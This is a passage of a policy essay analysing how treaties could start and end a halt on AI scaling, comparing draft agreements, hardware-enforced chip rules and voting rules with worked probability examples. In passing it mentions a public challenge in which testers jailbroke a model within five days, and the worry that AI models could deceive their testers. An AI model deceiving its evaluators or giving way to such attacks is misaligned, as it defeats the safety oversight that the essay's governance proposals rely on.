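Progress in preparing for the risks is the only condition that Finke rates as highly accurate, but somebody has to judge that progress. A council of experts could, though governments might disagree with it about which risks matter and would see its power as a loss of sovereignty. A narrower test might require a capable model that never produces harmful output under attack. In one trial Finke describes, paid testers spent a combined 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none of them defeated it in all ten test cases. When the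 challenge was opened to the public, several people did so within five days, so a halt that ended after the first trial would have ended too early.

Finke's own proposal leaves the conditions for relaxing the limit to be decided during the agreement, which would last five years. A new organisation would propose the conditions, and the parties would have to agree on them. If they could not, they could jointly decide to extend the halt by two years or to terminate it.

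If the signatories agree on neither conditions nor an extension, the halt ends after five years. A government that wants to resume scaling therefore only has to reject both. Governments that fear unlimited scaling might accept quite weak conditions, since otherwise there would be none. Finke requires agreement because an organisation acting alone might set conditions that are too lax or too strict, and suggests that if unanimity seems unattainable, a chosen group of signatories could decide instead. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

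Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The fastest build of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so members could respond before an outsider with enough chips overtook them. About 28 percent of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a shorter notice period. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

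The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, gave its members more power than that. After a minimum term, any member could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired at the end of 1936.

### Rules that expire inside the chips

All these agreements depend on governments to carry out the default outcome. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a way to build that outcome into hardware. Each AI chip would have a second, tamper-resistant processor that checks whether a computation follows agreed rules. The chip might, for example, block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety tests.

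In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign any new rules. Each set of rules lasts for a limited time, perhaps three months, and the chip locks down if its owner has not installed a new set by then. In a later version, the chip could instead revert to a restrictive baseline that still allows small computations, although Aarne and Petrie expect this to be very hard to build at first.

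Suppose there are three approvers, and the current rules allow training up to 10^25 operations until 31 March. If one approver refuses to sign new rules and nobody can extend the current ones, large-scale training stops everywhere on 1 April. That approver has started a halt alone, without a recommendation from experts, and all three must sign to end it.

Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver could use this threat to extract concessions. A state that had secretly broken the locks on its own chips could even refuse to sign to disable everyone else's chips. They would therefore let some of the approvers extend the current rules. If one signature is enough, the rules continue until every approver declines to extend them or all of them sign new ones. This works like reverse consensus for the rules already in force. One approver could preserve a halt against the wishes of the other two, or preserve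 scaling if the current rules allowed it.

A single-signature extension also makes cheating easier, because an approver could sign stricter rules for everybody and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes this harder, but with three approvers, any two could threaten the third with a shutdown. Aarne and Petrie suggest technical remedies, such as having chips report which rules they are running, though an owner could claim that the chips in question had gone missing.

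They also consider leaving the veto in place, so that AI development could continue only with the consent of every major party. They think some people would find this justified because the consequences could be global and "potentially existential". They find the veto more workable if it applies only to chips used for research, so that a disagreement would not shut down AI services that hospitals or power grids rely on.

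Changing the rules is harder than keeping them because every approver must sign, so new restrictions can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Another option is a ratchet, which lets rules become more permissive but never stricter. This would reassure chip owners but prevent governments from responding to new evidence of danger.

### Limits that depend on safeguards

In November 2026 a leading developer, OpenAI, backed the idea of limiting AI progress. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki wanted companies to share a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence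 may go, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Downes (2026), a commentary with the same title, quotes the proposal's two principles. The first is that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The second is that passing each threshold should require "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". So the default is to stay below the threshold unless a company shows that its safeguards are sufficient.

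Downes calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Whether that is fair depends on who judges the safeguards, which the two principles don't specify. If each company judged its own safeguards, it could lift its own limit whenever it liked. If all the companies had to agree, any company could block a rival for commercial reasons. An outside body with the power to refuse would make the limit more meaningful, but companies or governments would still have to decide how to appoint it and whether anyone could overrule it.

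The burden of proof can matter as much as the voting rule. Scholefield and colleagues contrast two approaches in their review. One assumes that officials will have to show that a model is dangerous, perhaps through a trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. The other requires developers to provide evidence that it is safe. The UK's AI safety institute stated in 2024 that tests could not yet certify a system as safe. If that is still true, a strict demand for proof of safety would keep a halt in place indefinitely, but a halt might never start if officials first had to meet a strict demand for proof of danger.

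### Comparing the defaults

In the table, the chip-based design appears twice because its default depends on whether approvers can extend the current rules.

| Proposal | Who can start or tighten a halt | If the members disagree | Who can relax or end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | The treaty starts it, and an agency can adjust the limit | No voting rule | The agency, on compelling evidence of safety |
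| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | The agreement starts it, and the US and China can tighten it together | The existing limit stays, and emergency changes lapse after 30 days | The US and China together |
| The book's treaty | The treaty starts it, and a council majority can tighten it | The majority decides, and a tied vote defeats the change | A council majority for the limit, all states for amendments |
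| Finke | The agreement starts it | It ends after five years | The parties, by agreeing on conditions |
| Chips without extensions (Aarne and Petrie) | Any approver, by refusing to sign new rules | Chips lock down or revert to the baseline | All approvers together |
| Chips with one-signature extensions (Aarne and Petrie) | All approvers together | The current rules continue if one approver extends them | All approvers together |
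| OpenAI | Companies that agree on a limit | Not settled | A company that shows sufficient safeguards, with the judge not settled |

None of these proposals applies reverse consensus to a newly recommended halt. A search of research preprints found no other draft that does, but it did not cover the wider web or online forums. The closest provisions all preserve measures already in force, such as MIRI's original ban or the chip rules that one approver can extend.

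One likely reason is that the drafters want a halt from the first day. Scher and colleagues reject waiting and pausing later, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so they have little use for a rule about how a future halt would begin. Such a rule would suit governments that are not ready to stop now but want to be able to stop quickly.

The MIRI draft would need only a small change to Article III to adopt reverse consensus. An emergency reduction in the limit by the Director-General would stay in force after thirty days unless the United States and China both voted to reject it.

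## Should a recommended halt on AI scaling stand unless every state votes to override it?

No draft agreement uses reverse consensus to start a halt or includes an argument for doing so. The case below, the cost condition, the voting calculations and the comparison of five versions are therefore original analysis. Any numbers in them without a named source are assumptions.

The case for reverse consensus is that it lets a single cautious state prevent scaling from resuming before it is safe. States that halt scaling unnecessarily lose some months of progress and can then resume, but if they resume when it is unsafe, they may get no chance to correct the mistake. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, treats the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

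The rule also prevents a government whose companies lead in AI from blocking a halt alone, even though it has the most to lose. That government would have to persuade every other government to vote for an override, including those that expect to share the danger but little of the profit.

A recommended halt also takes effect while governments are still arguing about it, and Gan's model shows why this could matter. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything. At full speed, the chance of catastrophe over this period is 75 percent, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. A one-year pause at the start, with research computers switched to safety work, cuts it to 15 percent. Each month of pause reduces the risk less the later it comes. After month 16.7,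 a pause increases the risk because the existing AI model is already dangerous and few later models are left to make safer. A halt negotiated over the first 17 months would therefore come too late to help.

These figures depend heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Delaying the pause can also lower the risk more. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn early on goes out of date, the best time to start is month 9.2, which lowers the risk by 48 percentage points, compared with 45 for an immediate start. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also favours a late pause, after developers have a highly capable system to study but before they deploy it widely. A halt that waits for a recommendation could be timed this way, unlike a ban that begins with the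 treaty.

### When a halt is worth keeping

Let *q* be the probability that resuming now would cause a disaster that waiting would prevent, and *L* the loss from that disaster. Let *c* be the monthly cost of a needless halt, and *D* the number of months it would last. Resuming carries an expected loss of *qL*. Keeping the halt carries an expected loss of (1 − *q*)*cD*, because the halt is needless with probability 1 − *q*. It is therefore worth keeping if

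*qL* > (1 − *q*)*cD*

which means that *q* must be greater than *cD*/(*L* + *cD*). Suppose the disaster would cost as much as losing 50 years, or 600 months, of the benefits that a halt delays.

| A needless halt would last | Keep the halt if the probability of a preventable disaster is above |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1% |
| 2 years | 3.8% |
| 5 years | 9.1% |
| 20 years | 28.6% |
| 50 years | 50% |

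If the danger has a 2 percent probability, a halt that would end within six months is worth keeping, but one that might last five years is not. If a voting rule makes a halt hard to end, the danger must therefore be greater to justify starting one.

The thresholds depend on how bad the disaster would be. If it were 100 times worse, the threshold for a five-year halt would fall from 9.1 percent to 0.1 percent. Someone who thinks human extinction is at stake might therefore accept a very long halt on weak evidence. But a longer halt still requires stronger evidence than a shorter one at any value of *L*.

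The condition also requires that waiting make it safer to resume scaling. In Gan's model, another month of pause is worthwhile if the safety knowledge it adds, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger of running today's models for that month. At the start of the 18 months, one month of pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent, even if the share of computing power used for safety stays at its usual 5 percent. If safety research achieves nothing, the pause only adds a month of exposure to existing models.

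Even campaigners for a slowdown usually want it to end. Semafor describes the AI Futures Project's plan of July 2026 as a temporary pause on the most advanced AI research by the United States and China. The plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If a full halt lasted until then and proved unnecessary, it would waste about 13 years. In the example, the threshold for a loss of that length is about 21 percent.

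### The last state to agree

A state that is behind in AI may not want a halt to end. The AI Futures Project's estimates, which Gan uses, put the leading country four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Under a computation limit, the rival can keep improving its models up to the limit while the leader stands still. The rival would have a reason to refuse an override for at least that year, and perhaps longer if the leader has more chips and would pull ahead again. It could conceal this reason by saying that the evidence of safety had not yet convinced it.

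Such a state would also lose from a needless halt, because it would wait longer for new medicines and economic growth. But it would bear only its own share of the loss that its vote imposed on everyone.

An override could fail even if no state wanted the freeze for its own sake. Suppose each state independently has a 0.9 probability of agreeing to resume.

| States that must all agree | Probability that they do |
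|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 15 | 0.21 |
| 190 | About two in a billion |

For 190 states to have an even chance of agreeing, each would have to be 99.6 percent likely to agree.

Real votes are correlated, because governments read the same expert reports, react to the same events and follow their allies. If 190 states voted in six solid blocs, each with a 0.9 probability of agreeing to an override, the chance of an override would be 0.53. If they all voted as one bloc, it would be 0.9. A treaty could create blocs deliberately. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share a single vote on the rules for AI chips.

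Even if most states' votes are correlated, one state with opposing interests can block an override. The chance that all states agree can't exceed the chance that the least willing one does. If 189 states were certain to vote for resuming and the last had a 10 percent chance of joining them, the chance of an override would be 10 percent. Another vote a month later would probably fail too, because the last state's reason for refusing would not have changed.

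Payments can win over some of these states. If compensation raised each state's probability of agreeing from 0.9 to 0.98, the chance that five states all agree would rise from 59 to 90 percent. But the prospect of payment also gives willing states a reason to hold out. If this lowered each state's probability to 0.8, the chance would fall to 33 percent. And money may not persuade a government that sincerely expects a catastrophe, or a rival that values catching up more than anything the leader would offer.

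### An honest mistake

A state acting in good faith can also keep a halt going by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take some action alone and all want what is best for everyone. The group will act too often, because the member who most overestimates the benefits can act without the others' agreement. In 1859, for example, many people in Australia could have released wild rabbits. Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected them to do little harm, released some, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

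The same problem arises when any member can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the underworld if everything wept for him. One giantess refused, so he stayed there. Under reverse consensus, a single state could likewise keep a halt in place by refusing to end it.

Suppose that resuming AI scaling is beneficial, with a value of 1, and that each state's estimate equals this value plus an independent random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each state has a 16 percent chance of wrongly judging that resuming would do harm. The chance that at least one state makes this mistake is 58 percent with five states, 93 percent with 15, and nearly 100 percent with 190.

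A state can reduce the problem by considering why it would be the only objector. If 14 other governments have similar evidence and all think resuming is safe, the fifteenth has probably made the largest error. In a simple case with four members, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each should act alone only if it estimates the value of acting at more than 1, instead of more than 0. For a halt the signs are reversed, so each of four states should block resumption only if it estimates the value of resuming at below −1.

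In the example, this restraint would cut the chance of a wrongful block from 50 percent to 9 percent. But if resuming would be harmful, with a value of −1, the chance that at least one of the four states blocks it would also fall, from almost 100 percent to 94 percent. The calculation assumes that very good and very bad outcomes are equally likely. If the worst outcome of resuming is much worse than the best outcome is good, states should be more willing to block than in this example.

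In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions usually keep the problem under control. Governments negotiate until all the powerful ones at least grudgingly accept a result, and they overrule the few weaker objectors. Under reverse consensus, they could not overrule those objectors. Armstrong expects the curse to be worst for extreme risks, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and counts future AI as all three.

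Without any limit, the developer most optimistic about safety decides whether to train a dangerous model, which is a reason for a halt. But under reverse consensus, the most pessimistic government decides whether training can resume, which is a reason against ending the halt this way. The rule replaces a bias toward training with a bias toward waiting. That may still be worthwhile if resuming too early is much worse than waiting too long.

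The start of a halt is better protected against mistakes than its end, because a government that overestimates the danger can't start one unless the expert body has recommended it. The end could have the same protection if the halt continued only while the body recommended it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the argument, points out that even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, since one person is as likely to err in one direction as the other. An expert body would be a better choice. Governments could "comply in action, defy in thought", as the paper puts it, by following the body's findings while continuing to disagree.

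The critical essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support restraining lone actors. This is a reason to leave a dissenting state some power over a halt, but that power could be time-limited.

### Pressure on the recommending body

Developers that want to avoid a halt would focus on influencing the expert body, since no state can bring about a halt that the body has not recommended. Many of the people who understand the largest models work for these companies or may want to later. A state that gains from a halt would instead try to place people on the body who are quick to see danger. Even without such influence, the body might hesitate to recommend a halt because its advice would take effect automatically, as the European Commission may have hesitated over deficit fines.

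Reverse consensus would still work better than ordinary consensus even if it made the expert body somewhat more reluctant to recommend halts. Suppose an advisory expert body recommends 90 percent of the halts that are needed, and states adopt a third of its recommendations. They then get 30 percent of the halts they need. Now suppose every recommendation takes effect under reverse consensus. The rule would then do worse only if the body recommended fewer than 30 percent of the needed halts.

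A treaty could limit the body's discretion to withhold a recommendation by tying it to a test result. In one version of *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme for AI developers, one auditor evaluates several companies' models, and all the companies pause if any model fails. They resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. A fixed test is harder for a nervous official to ignore, but developers may learn to pass it without making their models safer, and it may miss a danger that nobody expected.

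### What a needless halt costs

Bostrom's 2026 paper makes a strong case against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligence might help cure. In Bostrom's simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left, but safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Building it at once would then give them a higher life expectancy than a permanent halt, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97 percent.

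A temporary halt can still be worthwhile, and its best length depends on how fast the technology becomes safer. With an initial risk of 20 percent, Bostrom's formula gives these results:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Best delay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 15 months |

Long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves slowly, waiting achieves little, and if it improves quickly, a short delay is enough.

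These results depend on the 1,400-year lifespans and on counting only people alive today. Bostrom's earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, also counted the people who might live in the far future, and concluded that safety matters more than speed even though delay means a very large loss. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead* calls the kind of acceleration the newer paper favours abhorrent in present circumstances. But neither of Bostrom's approaches gives a reason to continue a halt once waiting no longer makes AI safer.

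A halt may do less immediate harm than it sounds, because people could still use existing models while training is limited. IFP, a US think tank, suggests that when AI research becomes too risky, companies could move computing power and staff into spreading the AI they already have. In one of Gan's scenarios, a developer spends 7.5 months only on safety research, then resumes development with a larger safety budget. Its customers lose about half the value of its services over the first two years but only 4.1 percent over five. The five-year figure is low because development resumes on schedule, which reverse consensus can't guarantee.

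A longer halt can also make resuming more dangerous. In Gan's scenario, available computing power doubles every six months. If chip production kept that pace during a halt, developers would have four times as much after one year and about 1,000 times as much after five. Removing the limit overnight could then cause a very large jump in AI ability. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire. The growing danger would also give a state that refused to override the halt a better argument each year.

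States could avoid the jump by raising the limit in steps, as Finke envisages. In Gan's model, a developer that has paused for a year can match its original pace of progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. States might also agree more easily to a small increase than to ending the halt, because a small increase risks less.

The voting rule also has no effect on a developer that hides its training runs or a state that leaves the treaty. Bostrom warns that a halt could push work into secret programmes or less cooperative countries. Departures could also change the vote, because the states most eager to resume would leave first and the rest would be more likely to keep the halt. The treaty would have to specify whether a departing state still counts towards "every state", and who decides whether it has left. Finke notes that many other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation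 Treaty did not recognise the withdrawal North Korea announced in 2003. Limits on leaving and ways to detect secret training therefore matter as much as the number of votes needed for an override.

### Five versions on one timeline

Suppose 15 states have joined a treaty, and in month 0 its expert body recommends a halt on AI scaling. The leading AI state and 11 others want to reject the halt. Two states support it because they fear the danger, and a third, the follower, supports it because that state is behind in AI. In month 6, the expert body reports that researchers have resolved the safety concern. Fourteen states now want to resume scaling, but the follower refuses.

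In the last column of the table, the only change is that the danger remains in month 6. The two worried states vote to override anyway because of the cost of the halt, so the vote is still 14 to one. The follower is now right to refuse, even though its motive is selfish.

| Who must agree to override | Month 0 | Month 6, danger resolved | Month 6, danger remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 states | The halt starts | It continues indefinitely | It continues |
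| All five members of a council | It starts if a supporter has a seat | It ends unless the follower has a seat | It ends too early unless the follower has a seat |
| Any 12 of the 15 states | The states override it at once | There is no halt to end | There is no halt to protect anyone |
| All states except the follower | The halt starts | It ends | It ends too early |
| All 15 states, with a 12-month sunset clause | The halt starts | It ends in month 12 | It continues if the body recommends renewal |

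Pure reverse consensus keeps any single state from blocking a halt, but it also lets any single state prolong one by refusing to vote for an override. Under the cost condition, a treaty with this rule would need much stronger evidence for a halt than a treaty whose halts ended on time.

The result for the council depends on its members. If the treaty chose five states by lot, there would be a 26 percent chance that no supporter had a seat, in which case the council would override the halt at once, and a 33 percent chance that the follower had a seat and could keep the halt going indefinitely. In the remaining 40 percent or so of draws, the halt would start in month 0 and end in month 6. A real council would more likely consist of the leading AI states, including the follower.

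The supermajority rule fails at the start only because 12 states oppose the halt. If an override took 13 votes, the halt would start in month 0 and end in month 6. But the drafters would have to choose the threshold years before they knew how governments would vote. Aarne and Petrie also expect major states to insist on enough votes to block new rules, because other states could otherwise combine against them. The leading AI state might demand the same protection against a halt.

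Excluding the follower from the vote works well if everybody agrees on who gains from the freeze, but the leader could accuse any supporter of wanting to catch up. If the treaty excluded every state that was behind, the leader might be the only one left with a vote. Excluding the follower could also stop the halt from starting if no other state supported it.

The sunset clause limits the needless part of the halt to six months. Because renewal depends on the expert body's judgement, the halt ends if the danger has passed and continues if it has not, even when the states vote the same way in both cases. The body is therefore a weak point at the end of the halt as well as the start. If it has lost its funding by month 12, or is afraid to recommend renewal, the halt ends whether or not scaling is safe.

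A shorter term would reduce the wasted months but give the body more chances to miss a needed renewal. Suppose a danger lasts three years and the body has a 95 percent chance of approving each renewal. With one-year terms, it has to renew the halt twice, and the halt lasts the full three years 90 percent of the time. With six-month terms, it has to renew five times, and the figure falls to 77 percent. With monthly terms, it has to renew 35 times, and the figure falls to 17 percent.

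The drafters could also make an override easier once the body finds the concern resolved, requiring all 15 states before that finding and perhaps ten after it. In the example, the 14 states could then end the halt in month 6 if the danger had passed, while the follower could keep it in force if the danger remained. This avoids the six wasted months but gives a captured body another way to end a halt too early.

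### Rules that every version needs

Governments can disable the body that recommends halts by blocking appointments to it, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body. Under pure reverse consensus, an empty body can't recommend new halts, but an existing halt continues. With a sunset clause, the existing halt also ends at its next deadline, so its opponents have more to gain from blocking appointments. Letting members stay until their replacements arrive would prevent this under either rule. In the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, the head of the technical body serves a four-year term that the Executive Council can renew once. A director hoping for a second term would have a reason not to anger the United States or China. A single, longer term would remove that reason, although the Council could still recall the director if both countries agreed.

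Governments could also stop the body's work by withholding money. Under the same draft, the Executive Council's members provide the regular budget, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. If either stopped paying, the body could lose much of its income. The treaty could require members to pay several years in advance, or finance the body through a small fee on each AI chip. Secure funding matters particularly if a small council controls overrides, because the same few governments might also control the budget.

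The body also needs a standard for recommending a halt. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that regulators could require each company to keep the existential risk it causes below 1 percent per month, as judged by outside assessors. A company at that limit would cause a risk of about 11 percent over a year. Five such companies, with independent risks, would together cause a risk of about 45 percent over a year. A standard for a worldwide halt would therefore have to cover the combined risk. For comparison, *New AI safety treaty paper out* cites a US nuclear regulator's goal of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years for each reactor.

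Nobody can yet measure the risk from a new AI model as precisely as engineers can measure the risk from a reactor, because engineers have decades of experience with reactor failures. The body would have to rely partly on judgement, which it should have to explain. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that people who make such decisions show that they understand the case for them. They would have to explain the case, reason with it, predict what follows from it, challenge it, and revise it when the evidence changes. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-written safety documents can look convincing even when no human understands them. They have designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

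A recommendation should also state what would end the halt. If the body fears that models can deceive their testers, for example, it could name the evidence that would settle the question. A state that wanted to prolong the halt would then find it harder to demand new evidence each time researchers met the old demand.

Finally, the body must be required to review the halt on fixed dates. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the technical body can pause a training run until it considers the run safe, with no deadline for deciding. At each review, the body would have to decide, yes or no, whether waiting another few months would still reduce the danger enough to justify the delay, and publish its reasons.

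The treaty must also settle what happens if the body misses a review. Opponents of the halt would try to delay the review if missing it ended the halt, and supporters would do the same if the halt continued. One compromise is to extend the halt once, by 60 days, while a substitute panel named in advance carries out the review. If the panel also fails to complete the review, the halt ends.
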